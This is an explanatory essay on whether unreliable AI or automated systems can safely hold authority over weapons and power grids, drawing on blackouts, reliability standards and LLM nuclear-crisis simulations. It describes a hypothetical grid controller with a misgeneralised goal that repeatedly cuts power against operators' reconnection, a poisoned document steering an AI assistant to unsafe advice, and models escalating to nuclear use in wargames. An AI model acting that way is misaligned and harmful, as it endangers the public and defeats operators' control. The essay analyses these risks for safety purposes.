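# Can an unreliable automated system safely hold authority over military or infrastructure decisions?

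## What does it mean for an automated system to hold authority?

An automated system holds authority over a decision when it can cause an action without a further human decision. A system that only gives advice leaves the action to a person, who can ignore the advice. Neither arrangement is new. Electricity companies have for decades let relays cut off faulty lines with nobody watching, and navies have had guns that fire at incoming missiles automatically since the 1980s. Armed forces and infrastructure operators are now giving AI models a growing part in decisions where one mistake can kill many people or leave a country without power. These models learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that an engineer wrote, and they make mistakes that even their developers often fail to predict.

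Suppose a grid company installs an automated controller that can open circuit breakers, the heavy switches that connect lines and districts to the network. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second. When a large power station drops out, the frequency of the alternating current falls, and if it falls far enough, other generators disconnect to protect themselves, which makes it fall further. The controller can stop the fall by quickly cutting off some customers, but doing so at the wrong moment or in the wrong place can black out a city unnecessarily.

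### Advice, authority and the place of the human

A controller that only advises recommends on screen that an operator open a certain breaker, while a controller with authority opens the breaker itself. The American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, make a similar distinction for operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power lines. Their *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* (December 2025) separates passive AI systems, whose recommendations engineers can put through their usual approval process, from active ones that directly influence control. The agencies urge caution with active systems because trouble can escalate before the operators know of it.

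An advisory system gains authority when it has both the means to affect the world and authorisation to use them. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, call these "affordances" and "permissions". For example, a command channel to a circuit breaker is an affordance, and a rule that lets the controller open the breaker without asking is a permission. An engineer can take back either, but if she cancels only the permission, a software fault or an intruder can still use the channel.

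People usually describe human involvement on a scale. With a human "in the loop", the controller requests approval for each action, such as opening a circuit breaker, and waits until a person gives it. With a human "on the loop", the controller might announce that it will open the breaker in thirty seconds, then do so unless the operator stops it. With the human "out of the loop", it opens the breaker immediately, without human involvement.

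Weapons fit this scale less neatly than one would expect. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Schneider, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote American policy on autonomous weapons, says that about 40 armed forces have fielded such systems since the early 1980s, and gives several examples. One is the Phalanx, a ship's gun. When more missiles are coming in than the crew can handle, an operator switches on an algorithm that picks and hits them. Another is a radar-hunting missile, which a pilot launches in the belief that there is an enemy radar ahead. After flying some distance, the missile turns on a seeker, finds a radar and destroys it, even if that radar is on the roof of a hospital. No human can stop the missile once the pilot has launched it. Newer munitions can fly to an area and run images through a classifier until one matches a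 target such as a Russian tank.

The scale does not distinguish who starts an action from who can still stop it, and in the missile's case the two differ. Horowitz also complains that nobody knows what "fully autonomous weapons" means, a phrase that the AI company Anthropic used in its dispute with the Pentagon. It is more informative to ask, for one function of one system, what a person decides and how late that person can still change the outcome.

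### Reliability, safety and security

Reliability is a matter of how often a system errs, safety of whether its errors cause harm, and security of whether somebody can make it err. CISA and ASD's ACSC keep the three apart too. By safety they mean physical safety, by security the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems, and they list reliability as a risk of its own. On grounds of reliability they conclude that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. (Such models, they report, typically sit in a company's business networks, with smaller predictive models closer to the machinery.)

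A system can easily have one of the three properties without another. A controller that wrongly disconnects one street lamp every week is unreliable but nearly harmless, while one that errs only once in twenty years is very reliable but dangerous if that error blacks out the country. A controller may also run for decades without an error even though it would obey anyone who found its password. Its record is not evidence of security if nobody tried to break in during that time.

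Safety also depends on what surrounds the system, as a blackout in Chile showed on 25 February 2025. *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025* (Velar, 2025), written on behalf of the national grid operator, describes the failure. One of the country's main lines was carrying 1,800 megawatts south, 90 per cent of its capacity, when workers resynchronised a communications module in the line's automatic protection. This type of protection compares the current at the two ends of a line and opens the breakers when the readings differ, as they do in a short circuit. It wrongly opened both circuits. A weaker link held the grid together for another 1.6 seconds before the grid split in two. The centre and south, 70 per cent of the system, collapsed in about 4 seconds, and the north lasted about 4 minutes. Most customers had power again after 9 hours, and all of them within 24.

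One wrong disconnection should not have caused the 2025 Chilean blackout. Other automatic schemes were in place to rebalance the grid by cutting off some customers, but part of that load shedding failed, and 1,450 megawatts of generation disconnected earlier than expected. In *Dynamic Behaviour and Instability During the 2025 Chilean Blackout*, Velar, Espinoza and colleagues (2026) simulated the event with every generator and scheme working as the grid code demands, and found that the country could likely have avoided the collapse. They work for the grid operator, and their finding puts much of the blame on the companies that own the equipment, but simulations by Chilean universities, which Velar also presents, support the same conclusion.

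The protection disconnected a line without cause, and the load shedding failed to disconnect customers when it should have. These are opposite errors, and designers can often trade one for the other by making a device more or less sensitive. They would like a safe state, meaning a condition in which they can leave the system without causing serious harm, such as a reactor being shut down. An open breaker is a safe state for the line, which can no longer overheat, but not for a hospital that the line supplies.

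### One disconnection, four causes

Chile's blackout was an ordinary failure, a harmful error that nobody intended. The interior minister ruled out an attack, as pv magazine (2025) reported, and the line's owner, ISA Interchile, spoke of an "unwanted activation" of the protection. The case is borderline, though, because the workers had neither told the national dispatch centre nor obtained a work permit, according to the grid operator's findings in AméricaEconomía's *ISA InterChile caused a mega-outage with an uninformed maneuver* (2025). An unapproved intervention can thus cause an ordinary failure, but this one would not have been ordinary if the workers had secretly altered what the protection does.

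A compromise is a hidden change to an automated system that an insider or outsider makes without the approval of the people accountable for it. On 17–18 December 2016, a cyberattack cut power to part of Kyiv for an hour. In *Industroyer* (2017), researchers at the security company ESET described malicious software that could directly operate a substation's switches and circuit breakers, but they had not yet confirmed that the attackers used it in Kyiv. CCDCOE's *Industroyer*, an entry in a NATO-affiliated research centre's case collection, lists the attack under that software's name and gives the target as the Pivnichna substation near the city.

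Misuse occurs when a controller (a person or organisation with legitimate power to direct, configure or update the system) uses it for ends that their office does not permit. Controllers already have access, so they do not need to break in. On 16 January 2001, a trader at the energy company Enron telephoned a Las Vegas power plant that Enron controlled and asked the staff to "come up with a reason to go down". An employee suggested maintenance as the pretext. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Tapes Reveal Enron’s Power Plant Rigging* that the plant stopped for several hours the next day, while rolling blackouts hit northern and central California. The 52-megawatt plant is unlikely to have caused the blackouts alone, but CBS News reported that Enron secretly shut plants down to bring on the crisis and profit from it. The trader needed the staff to cooperate, but a command would have been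 enough if an automated system had run the plant.

The remaining cause is an AI model that pursues an aim nobody gave it. In an invented example, engineers train a grid controller in a simulator to keep customers supplied. In the simulator, the alarm panel is quiet exactly when customers are well supplied, and the model learns to keep the panel quiet instead. For years nobody can tell that it has learned the wrong aim. Then a heatwave sets off alarms from a healthy district, and the model disconnects the district to silence them. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the system behaves correctly under training conditions but pursues a different effective goal when conditions change.

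Nobody intended that blackout either, but it is a case of misalignment rather than an ordinary failure, because the sensors and the code all worked and the model acts to keep the district dark. If an operator reconnects the district, the model will open the breaker again. Stix and colleagues draw the same distinction between misalignment and what they call pure malfunction. They add that pure malfunctions might still occur occasionally even if researchers solved the alignment problem, which is the problem of making an AI system's aims match those of the people it serves.

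In all four cases a breaker opens and a district loses power, and the breaker's log may look the same each time, but the remedies have little in common. Requiring a second controller to agree before the breaker opens guards well against a random fault in one machine, but it is useless against a manager who commands both. It also does little against a mistaken aim if both machines run copies of the same model, since the copies share that aim. Engineers call one fault that disables several safeguards at once a common-cause failure. Strong passwords guard against attackers like those in Kyiv, but they would not have slowed Enron.

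### Formal and effective control

An operator with the right to stop an automated system at any time has formal control over it. Effective control is the ability to notice what the system is doing, judge it and change it in time. Thapa and colleagues argue that frontier AI widens the gap between formal and effective control. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Another is speed, since a system that acts faster than people can check it may do something irreversible before anyone looks.

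A survey of 226 papers and reports, 40 of which bear on control, illustrates the gap between formal and actual authority with an AI assistant at a transmission company. An attacker tampers with a document that the assistant consults, and during an emergency the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. The operator may well accept it, because she is short of time and tired of alarms, and the recommendation looks like normal procedure. If she does, the assistant has in effect made the decision, although its formal role is only to advise, and the attacker has made it through the assistant. The survey describes mechanisms by which control can be lost but does not measure how common any of them is.

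*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the outcome is not a foregone conclusion. This requires a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, in which each round of sensing also measures what the last intervention did. The loop must run often enough, since a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year will not keep a room warm even if it has all the right parts. The system also needs enough capacity to deal with whatever conditions arise. The paper distinguishes what a system *can* do from what it *will* do, because a powerful heater set never to run at full power still leaves the room cold in a blizzard.

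Chile's operators had formal authority over the grid, but at several points they could not use it. During the collapse itself, they could not sense, decide and act within 4 seconds. During the recovery they had hours, but several of the computer systems that show regional centres the state of the equipment and let them switch it stopped working. One of the largest transmission companies lost its system for three hours. For a while, staff with the authority to restore the lines could not see them. Several power stations that should have restarted the grid also failed to synchronise with it.

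People can have effective control over a machine that acts faster than they do. Nobody can veto a protective relay during a short circuit, but engineers control it beforehand through its settings and through limits on what it can disconnect. Chin and colleagues give the similar example of a delivery company that directs its drivers through routes and bonuses without driving the vehicles itself. They argue that people need to control the outcome they care about, which need not mean commanding the AI system itself. A grid company could lose command of its controller and still supply power if it can disconnect the controller and run the network by other means. However, control exercised in advance covers only the situations that somebody foresaw.

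### Why weapons and power grids belong together

Stix and colleagues group critical infrastructure and the military with AI research as high-stakes settings. An error in either can hurt many people. The harm can be complete before anyone reacts, and it is often irreversible. Nobody can recall the radar-hunting missile, and although Chile restored its electricity within a day, that is far too late for a patient whose ventilator has stopped.

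Both fields also delegate because the human is too slow or out of reach. Russian jamming kept cutting the radio link between Ukrainian pilots and their attack drones, so some Ukrainian weapons can now fly the last kilometre alone and attack targets from a stored library. Anyone arguing against delegation has to account for the fact that requiring a person to approve every action would make such a drone useless when the link is cut, and would leave a grid without protection.

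In his interview with Schneider, Horowitz argues that an unreliable weapon is by definition a bad weapon, so military commanders whose lives depend on it have every incentive to make it reliable. He argues that the fair test is whether it performs at least as well as the weapons it replaces. This argument is strong for ordinary failure but much weaker for misuse, since a commander who means to misuse a weapon also wants one that works.

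Whether an unreliable system can safely hold authority depends on which decisions it may take without a further human decision, how often it errs, and how it can be stopped. Evidence can bear on the question only when these are specified, not when it is asked of "AI" or "the grid" in general. An error rate that is tolerable for opening one line for a minute may be intolerable for blacking out a region. The error rate also matters less where somebody can halt the system before the harm is done, and more where, as in Chile, there are 4 seconds to do it.

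## How reliable must a system be before it may decide?

The strongest argument for letting machines decide is that some protective tasks are too fast for people. Relays on a high-voltage line typically detect a short circuit and open the breakers in about a tenth of a second, before an operator could react to a warning light. A nuclear reactor's protection system stops the chain reaction by inserting control rods within seconds of a dangerous reading. Phalanx, the automatic ship's gun, fires at missiles in the last kilometre or two of their flight, and a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 1,500 metres in 5 seconds.

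### What makes older automatic systems acceptable

Relays and reactor shutdown systems only measure a few physical quantities, such as current, pressure or temperature, and take one kind of action when a reading crosses a limit. Engineers understand the conditions these systems work in well, because a short circuit follows the same physics in every substation. Utilities have run large numbers of nearly identical relays for decades, and technicians can test one by feeding it a simulated fault current. When a reading is doubtful, the system can fall back on a safe state by switching off the line or shutting down the reactor.

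Phalanx has no safe state, because holding fire leaves the ship open to a missile and firing may hit a friendly aircraft. Navies accept Phalanx because few things other than missiles fly straight at a warship that fast, and because the crew can keep the automatic mode off until it expects an attack. They also tolerate more risk than a civil operator would. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones. Protection from the enemy depends largely on sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple, conservative design needed to protect against the system's own faults.

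Even a narrow task and a long record do not rule out harmful errors, as the wrongly disconnected line in Chile showed.

### Decisions without a safe wrong answer

A reactor operator who distrusts an instrument can shut the reactor down and lose a day's electricity. An air-defence crew has no such cheap way out. Let *p* be the probability that an approaching aircraft is hostile, *F* the harm of firing at a harmless one, and *M* the harm of sparing a hostile one. Firing then does less expected harm than waiting when

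*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

The same formula applies to the reactor. If a meltdown is 10,000 times as bad as a needless shutdown, shutting down is the better choice once the probability of real danger exceeds about 1 in 10,000. Designers can therefore make a reactor's protection very sensitive and accept false alarms. On a warship the two harms are closer in size, since a missile can kill the crew and a mistaken shot can kill an airliner's passengers, as one from the American cruiser Vincennes did in 1988. If the two harms, *F* and *M*, are equal, the threshold for firing is one half.

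A warning of nuclear attack is the extreme case. Launching on a false alarm starts a nuclear war, while ignoring a real one may leave a country without a government or the means to retaliate. Real attacks are so rare that even a very good warning system's alarms would usually be false. Suppose an attack comes once in 1,000 years, and the system never misses one but gives one false alarm per decade. Over 1,000 years, 100 of its 101 alarms would be false. Cutting false alarms to one per century would still leave ten for each real one. In 1983, a machine set to launch on any alarm would have launched on one that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged to be false.

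Time pressure can be an argument for automation. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary, leaders have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming strike and choose a response, and manoeuvring hypersonic missiles cut that to under 10. A state can also reduce this pressure without automating, by keeping missiles on submarines that would survive a first strike. Waiting is then less dangerous and closer to a safe state.

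### How engineers demonstrate reliability

The reliability a system needs depends on how often it decides and how much harm people will tolerate. If a grid controller makes 10,000 switching decisions a year, and the public would accept one needless blackout of a city per century, the controller can make that mistake at most once in a million decisions.

Engineers often express reliability requirements through IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems that use electronics or software. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times as strict as the one before. For safety systems that are rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard limits the probability that they fail when needed. For systems that work continuously, it limits dangerous failures per hour.

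| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free demands needed to show the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 30,000 |

The last column uses the rule of three to give the number of failure-free tests needed to meet the weaker limit of each level. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any *p* that would give a clean record a chance below 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can therefore claim with 95 per cent confidence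 that the probability of failure per trial is below about 3/*n*.

To show at most one failure in 100,000 demands, the strict end of SIL 4, testers need about 300,000 failure-free trials. At one trial a minute, day and night, this takes seven months. If the system fails once, they need about 474,000 trials instead. The grid controller above, with its limit of one failure in a million, needs 3 million failure-free trials.

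Reliability is even harder to demonstrate for systems that work continuously. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for civil airliners. The requirement is reasonable, since it still leaves about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the rule of three, demonstrating it takes 3 billion failure-free hours. That is about 340,000 years for one system, or 340 years for 1,000 copies running at once.

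A clean record also predicts less than people tend to assume. If every failure rate seemed equally likely at the start, a system that has run for ten years without failing has only a 50% chance of running another ten without a failure.

Fixing each fault as it appears can make a program more reliable, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini found this pattern in failure data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, they estimated that the program would run for 289 units of time before the next one, and testing had already taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the estimate had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times the new estimate. Returns diminish because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly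 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one, and gaining confidence that it hasn't requires running the program for a long time again.

In the same year, Ricky Butler and George Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also examined the popular workaround of having several teams write the program separately and multiplying the versions' small failure probabilities. The multiplication is valid only if the versions fail independently, which Butler and Finelli argued nobody can establish by experiment at such low failure rates.

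*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points to the same difficulty in IEC 61508. The standard highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, yet it also notes that very high reliability is extremely hard to demonstrate that way. For the most critical functions, engineers therefore rely on evidence beyond failure counts, such as a design simple enough to analyse completely. Complete analysis is feasible for a simple relay, but much less so for complex software. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining testing with other evidence lets engineers justify claims of higher reliability, but not of ultra-high reliability.

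### Why the calculation breaks down for systems that learn

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what the system will meet in use. Littlewood and Strigini stress this condition and add that there was no known way to convert a program's reliability in one environment into its reliability in another. Suppose a grid controller that learned its behaviour from data passes 300,000 simulated disturbances. Its designers can simulate only the kinds of disturbance they thought of. If the region then installs so much solar power that the network behaves differently every afternoon, those tests no longer represent the grid that the controller has to manage.

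The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) states that no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim of dependability must state which respects and conditions it covers. An engineer can state the conditions for a relay as ranges of current and voltage, but a language model accepts any text, and nobody can list the conditions under which it works.

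Engineers also cannot infer how software will behave on untested inputs the way they can infer what load a bridge will hold. A bridge that carries 40 tonnes will carry 39, but software can respond correctly to two similar inputs and fail on one between them. If the system is learned, engineers do not even have a written rule to inspect for such exceptions.

A learned system may also pass a test for the wrong reason. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes Napoleonic wargames played by language models. France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. A test based on real history would have made the model look well informed, although it seems to have been repeating the historical record. The same behavior could be disastrous in a crisis without precedent,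 and there is no history of nuclear war to learn from.

An adversary can make a system less reliable than it was in testing by choosing the inputs it handles worst. A relay doesn't face this problem with storms and short circuits. Suppose a weapon's image classifier misses one tank in 100,000 in a fair test. An enemy who finds a paint pattern that causes the error can put it on every tank, and the classifier may then miss nearly all of them. The test result was correct, but only for random pictures. AI Frontiers lists this weakness among the reasons states will not let AI decide on nuclear launch, since an opponent could steer the system by manipulating its data.

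Finally, test results apply only to the version tested. Developers update AI models often, and an update can change behaviour in ways they did not intend, so strictly speaking, the count of failure-free trials restarts at zero with each update.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Much of the recent evidence on how AI models handle decisions about war comes from simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three large language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They moved simultaneously, choosing from about 30 actions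 that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation had a small chance of replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and it informed only that model of the change.

Tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Full strategic war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 to it twice. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender.

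The behaviour of GPT-5.2 is the most troubling result for anyone who tests AI systems. It used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17 per cent of its games without a deadline, but in all of its games with one. A tester who had run only the games without a deadline would have judged it restrained. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes a consistent result from another set of AI simulations, in which first use tended to come when defeat in a conventional war looked imminent. It reports similar conclusions from tabletop exercises.

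The 95 per cent figure is a percentage of games. Games averaged about 31 decisions, so the figure does not mean that the models chose nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the figure to nuclear threats, but Payne's paper reports 95 per cent both for games in which both sides made nuclear signals and for games with tactical nuclear use.

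Critics have attacked the design as well as the headlines. The LessWrong forum post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects to Payne's remark that GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to reach full strategic war, because the accident rule took it there both times. The correction is fair, although GPT-5.2 had already chosen a wide nuclear campaign in one game and a final nuclear warning in the other.

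A broader objection is that the games reveal little about how a real crisis would unfold. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that the games provide data on language models, not on the people who would fight a war. They also think the escalation is unsurprising, because the published literature on nuclear strategy focuses on threats and resolve, and governments overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. The models learned from those texts, which explains their behaviour but does not make it acceptable, because a military that bought such a model would get the same training with it.

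League and Dawson suspect that the rules of the game explain Payne's results. They set up a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, played by AI models that could set their own aims and describe any move in free text. The states avoided war, and did so again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used. They ran each version only a few times, and they say they cannot tell whether the objective, the free choice of moves or the models made the difference from Payne's results. If the objective is the cause, designers could change it, but armed forces give objectives to everyone they employ, so a model that is restrained only when it has nothing to win would not stay restrained in military service.

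A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used multiple-choice questions instead of a game. The study, a project of the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested eight language models on 151 scenarios. The researchers changed the country that the model advised and added sentences to the text, turning the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Each model answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers in total. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the options were to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, and to threaten or use nuclear force.

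All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. The researchers had no correct answers against which to grade the models, but a model that recommends a nuclear threat in some runs and not in others must sometimes be wrong, unless both answers are acceptable in the same crisis. Part of the variation comes from temperature, a setting that allows some chance in a model's choice of words. A lower setting would probably make the answers more uniform, but not necessarily better. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also recommended nuclear use most often.

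Even so, Gemini did this in only 1.9 per cent of its escalation answers, and every other model did it less. Repetition explains part of the gap between this figure and Payne's 95 per cent. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of it happening at least once in a game of 31 decisions would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 per cent. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences between the two set-ups, since Payne's models faced an opponent and could win or lose. An error rate that looks small for one piece of advice can therefore be too high for a system that makes many decisions.

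Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use in the study. Its thousands of answers do not put a very low bound on its failure rate, because answers to variants of one scenario are not independent trials, so Jensen and colleagues treat the scenario as the unit of analysis. By the rule of three, 76 scenarios without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate near 4 per cent, and only for crises that resemble those 76. SIL 4 requires a failure rate at least 400 times lower than that bound.

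In the study, the models' advice also depended on which country they were advising and how the question was worded. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be justified, because states have different nuclear doctrines. It is harder to justify the effect of adding two sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as an option. These sentences raised DeepSeek's rate by 8 percentage points and those of two other models by about 4, while the remaining five showed no significant change.

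Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and Jensen and colleagues do not endorse it either. They are concerned about the advice that models give to the people who decide. The simulations are indirect evidence about giving models authority over lesser decisions, but nothing in them suggests that current language models approach the reliability that engineers require of a shutdown system.

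### Inevitable accidents and fallible people

Better testing might narrow that gap, but one argument is that no amount of testing could close it. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to weapons. According to this theory, accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts that seem unrelated affect one another in ways that nobody planned. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to step in.

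Scharre's main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant on 28 March 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started automatically, but somebody had left a valve in their line closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. The reactor overheated and shut down automatically, as designed. Its core continued to give off heat, the pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open while its indicator failed. The chain of failures took 13 seconds. The operators took 8 minutes to discover the closed valve and 2 hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck one, by which time a third of the cooling water had escaped.

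Automatic shutdown also worked at Fukushima in 2011. An earthquake cut the power, the three active reactors stopped, and backup generators started to run the cooling pumps. Then a tsunami flooded 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators, a common-cause failure, and the three reactors melted down. A reactor that has shut down stays safe only while something cools it, so automatic shutdown, the best example of a safe automatic decision, depends on equipment that it does not control.

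Any system with a failure rate above zero will eventually fail, including a human crew, so the inevitability of failure is not enough to rule out delegation. Scharre concedes that automated systems may well do better than humans under normal conditions, and he notes that human drivers killed more than 30,000 people a year in the United States. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that people err often enough in surgery that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk. League and Dawson also think AI in wargames should be judged against human play, not perfection.

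An automated system's errors should be compared with human errors where possible. This requires counting both on the same cases, which is feasible for routine switching on a grid and impossible for nuclear war. For crises short of nuclear war, there is little evidence. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to their scenarios. Payne cites one of the few direct comparisons, a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models acted more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models tested are now old.

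Average error rates also don't show how errors cluster. If 1,000 grid operators each make one serious mistake per decade, at different times, the network has about 100 mistakes a year and can absorb them one by one. Replacing the operators with 1,000 copies of an automated controller that share a fault which appears once per decade would keep the average at 100 a year, but all 1,000 mistakes would happen at once and might black out the country. Scharre's most persuasive point about weapons is similar: a faulty autonomous weapon can go on attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and every weapon of the same type may do so simultaneously. To be as safe as the people it replaces, a widely copied system would have to err much less often than they do, or its owners would have to limit how much damage the copies can do together.

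Scharre recommends keeping a person in the loop wherever possible, because someone who approves each shot can stop after the first wrong one. This works only if the person notices the mistake. In 2003, the crew of an American Patriot battery approved an attack on a British aircraft that the system had mistaken for a missile.

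## Does a human who approves each decision make it safe?

A person who approves each of a machine's decisions can prevent only the mistakes she recognises. Armed forces still often respond to worries about AI by pointing to human approval. The New Indian Express reported that during the 2026 war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said AI helped his staff get through huge amounts of information but humans made the final decisions about what to attack and when.

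Suppose an automated grid controller proposes 10,000 switching actions a year, and 10 of them would needlessly black out a town. An operator who catches nine of the ten leaves one blackout, while one who clicks "approve" every time leaves all ten, though both count as human control under the rulebook. Rejecting sound proposals also does harm. If the operator wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them, she blocks about 100 a year, some of which would have protected the grid.

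To catch errors, an approver needs information from a source other than the machine she is checking, enough time to use it, the competence to interpret it, and the freedom to refuse without being punished or ignored. Having three of these rarely makes up for lacking the fourth. For example, extra time doesn't help an operator who can see only the controller's own display, because she has nothing to check it against.

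### Petrov's reasons for doubt

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported one American missile launch, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm, although he later called this a fifty-fifty guess at best. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the warning.

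Petrov had reasons to doubt the alarm that did not come from the computer. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and had flaws. As he told the BBC in 2013, radar operators also said that they saw no missiles, but the protocol required him to go by the computer. He credited his civilian education for his decision, saying that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders. His superiors later reprimanded him for failing to fill in the logbook.

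Petrov's case is weaker evidence for human judgement than people often think. Nearly all missile-attack alarms are false, so an officer who rejected every one without looking at it would almost always be right. Petrov's correct answer is therefore little evidence that he would have recognised a real attack. His role was also advisory, and he did not control the missiles. His reasoning is more instructive than the outcome, because he compared the alarm with facts the computer did not use.

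In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) recommends building this kind of comparison into American early warning, so that leaders can always check an AI system's conclusions against independent sources. He also suggests using several algorithms trained on different data. That would help against a flaw in one training set, but less against the error of 1983, because all the algorithms would have analyzed the same satellite's images, with the same flash of sunlight.

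### Patriot crews and the habit of trust

The American Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in March 2003, killing both airmen, had almost none of Petrov's advantages. Its computer classified the returning aircraft as a radar-hunting missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had little of the information that other units had about the airspace.

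The British Ministry of Defence's accident report found that the crew's training had prepared them for generic threats and taught them to fire early and trust the system, but had not focused on spotting false alarms. The report adds that if they had held fire a little longer, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had a strong reason not to wait because they believed they were under attack.

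Ten days later, a Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the computer had reported an incoming ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, before anyone had meant to approve a shot. An approver has to know which actions the system will treat as approval.

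Trusting the system by default was also a poor policy in that war. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board noted in 2005 that friendly flights had outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, a system that mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile will produce about four false alarms for every real missile. Crews who had trained mainly on real attacks would have learned to expect that most alarms were real.

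### When the machine was right

The human is not necessarily the better judge, so a person who overruled the system more often would not always make safer decisions. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the ship shot it down with missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

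The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner correctly, and its recordings show the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members told the captain that it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them. The US Navy's investigation attributed these errors to stress and to the crew unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected. Commander David Carlson, on the nearby frigate Sides, had judged the same aircraft not to be a threat.

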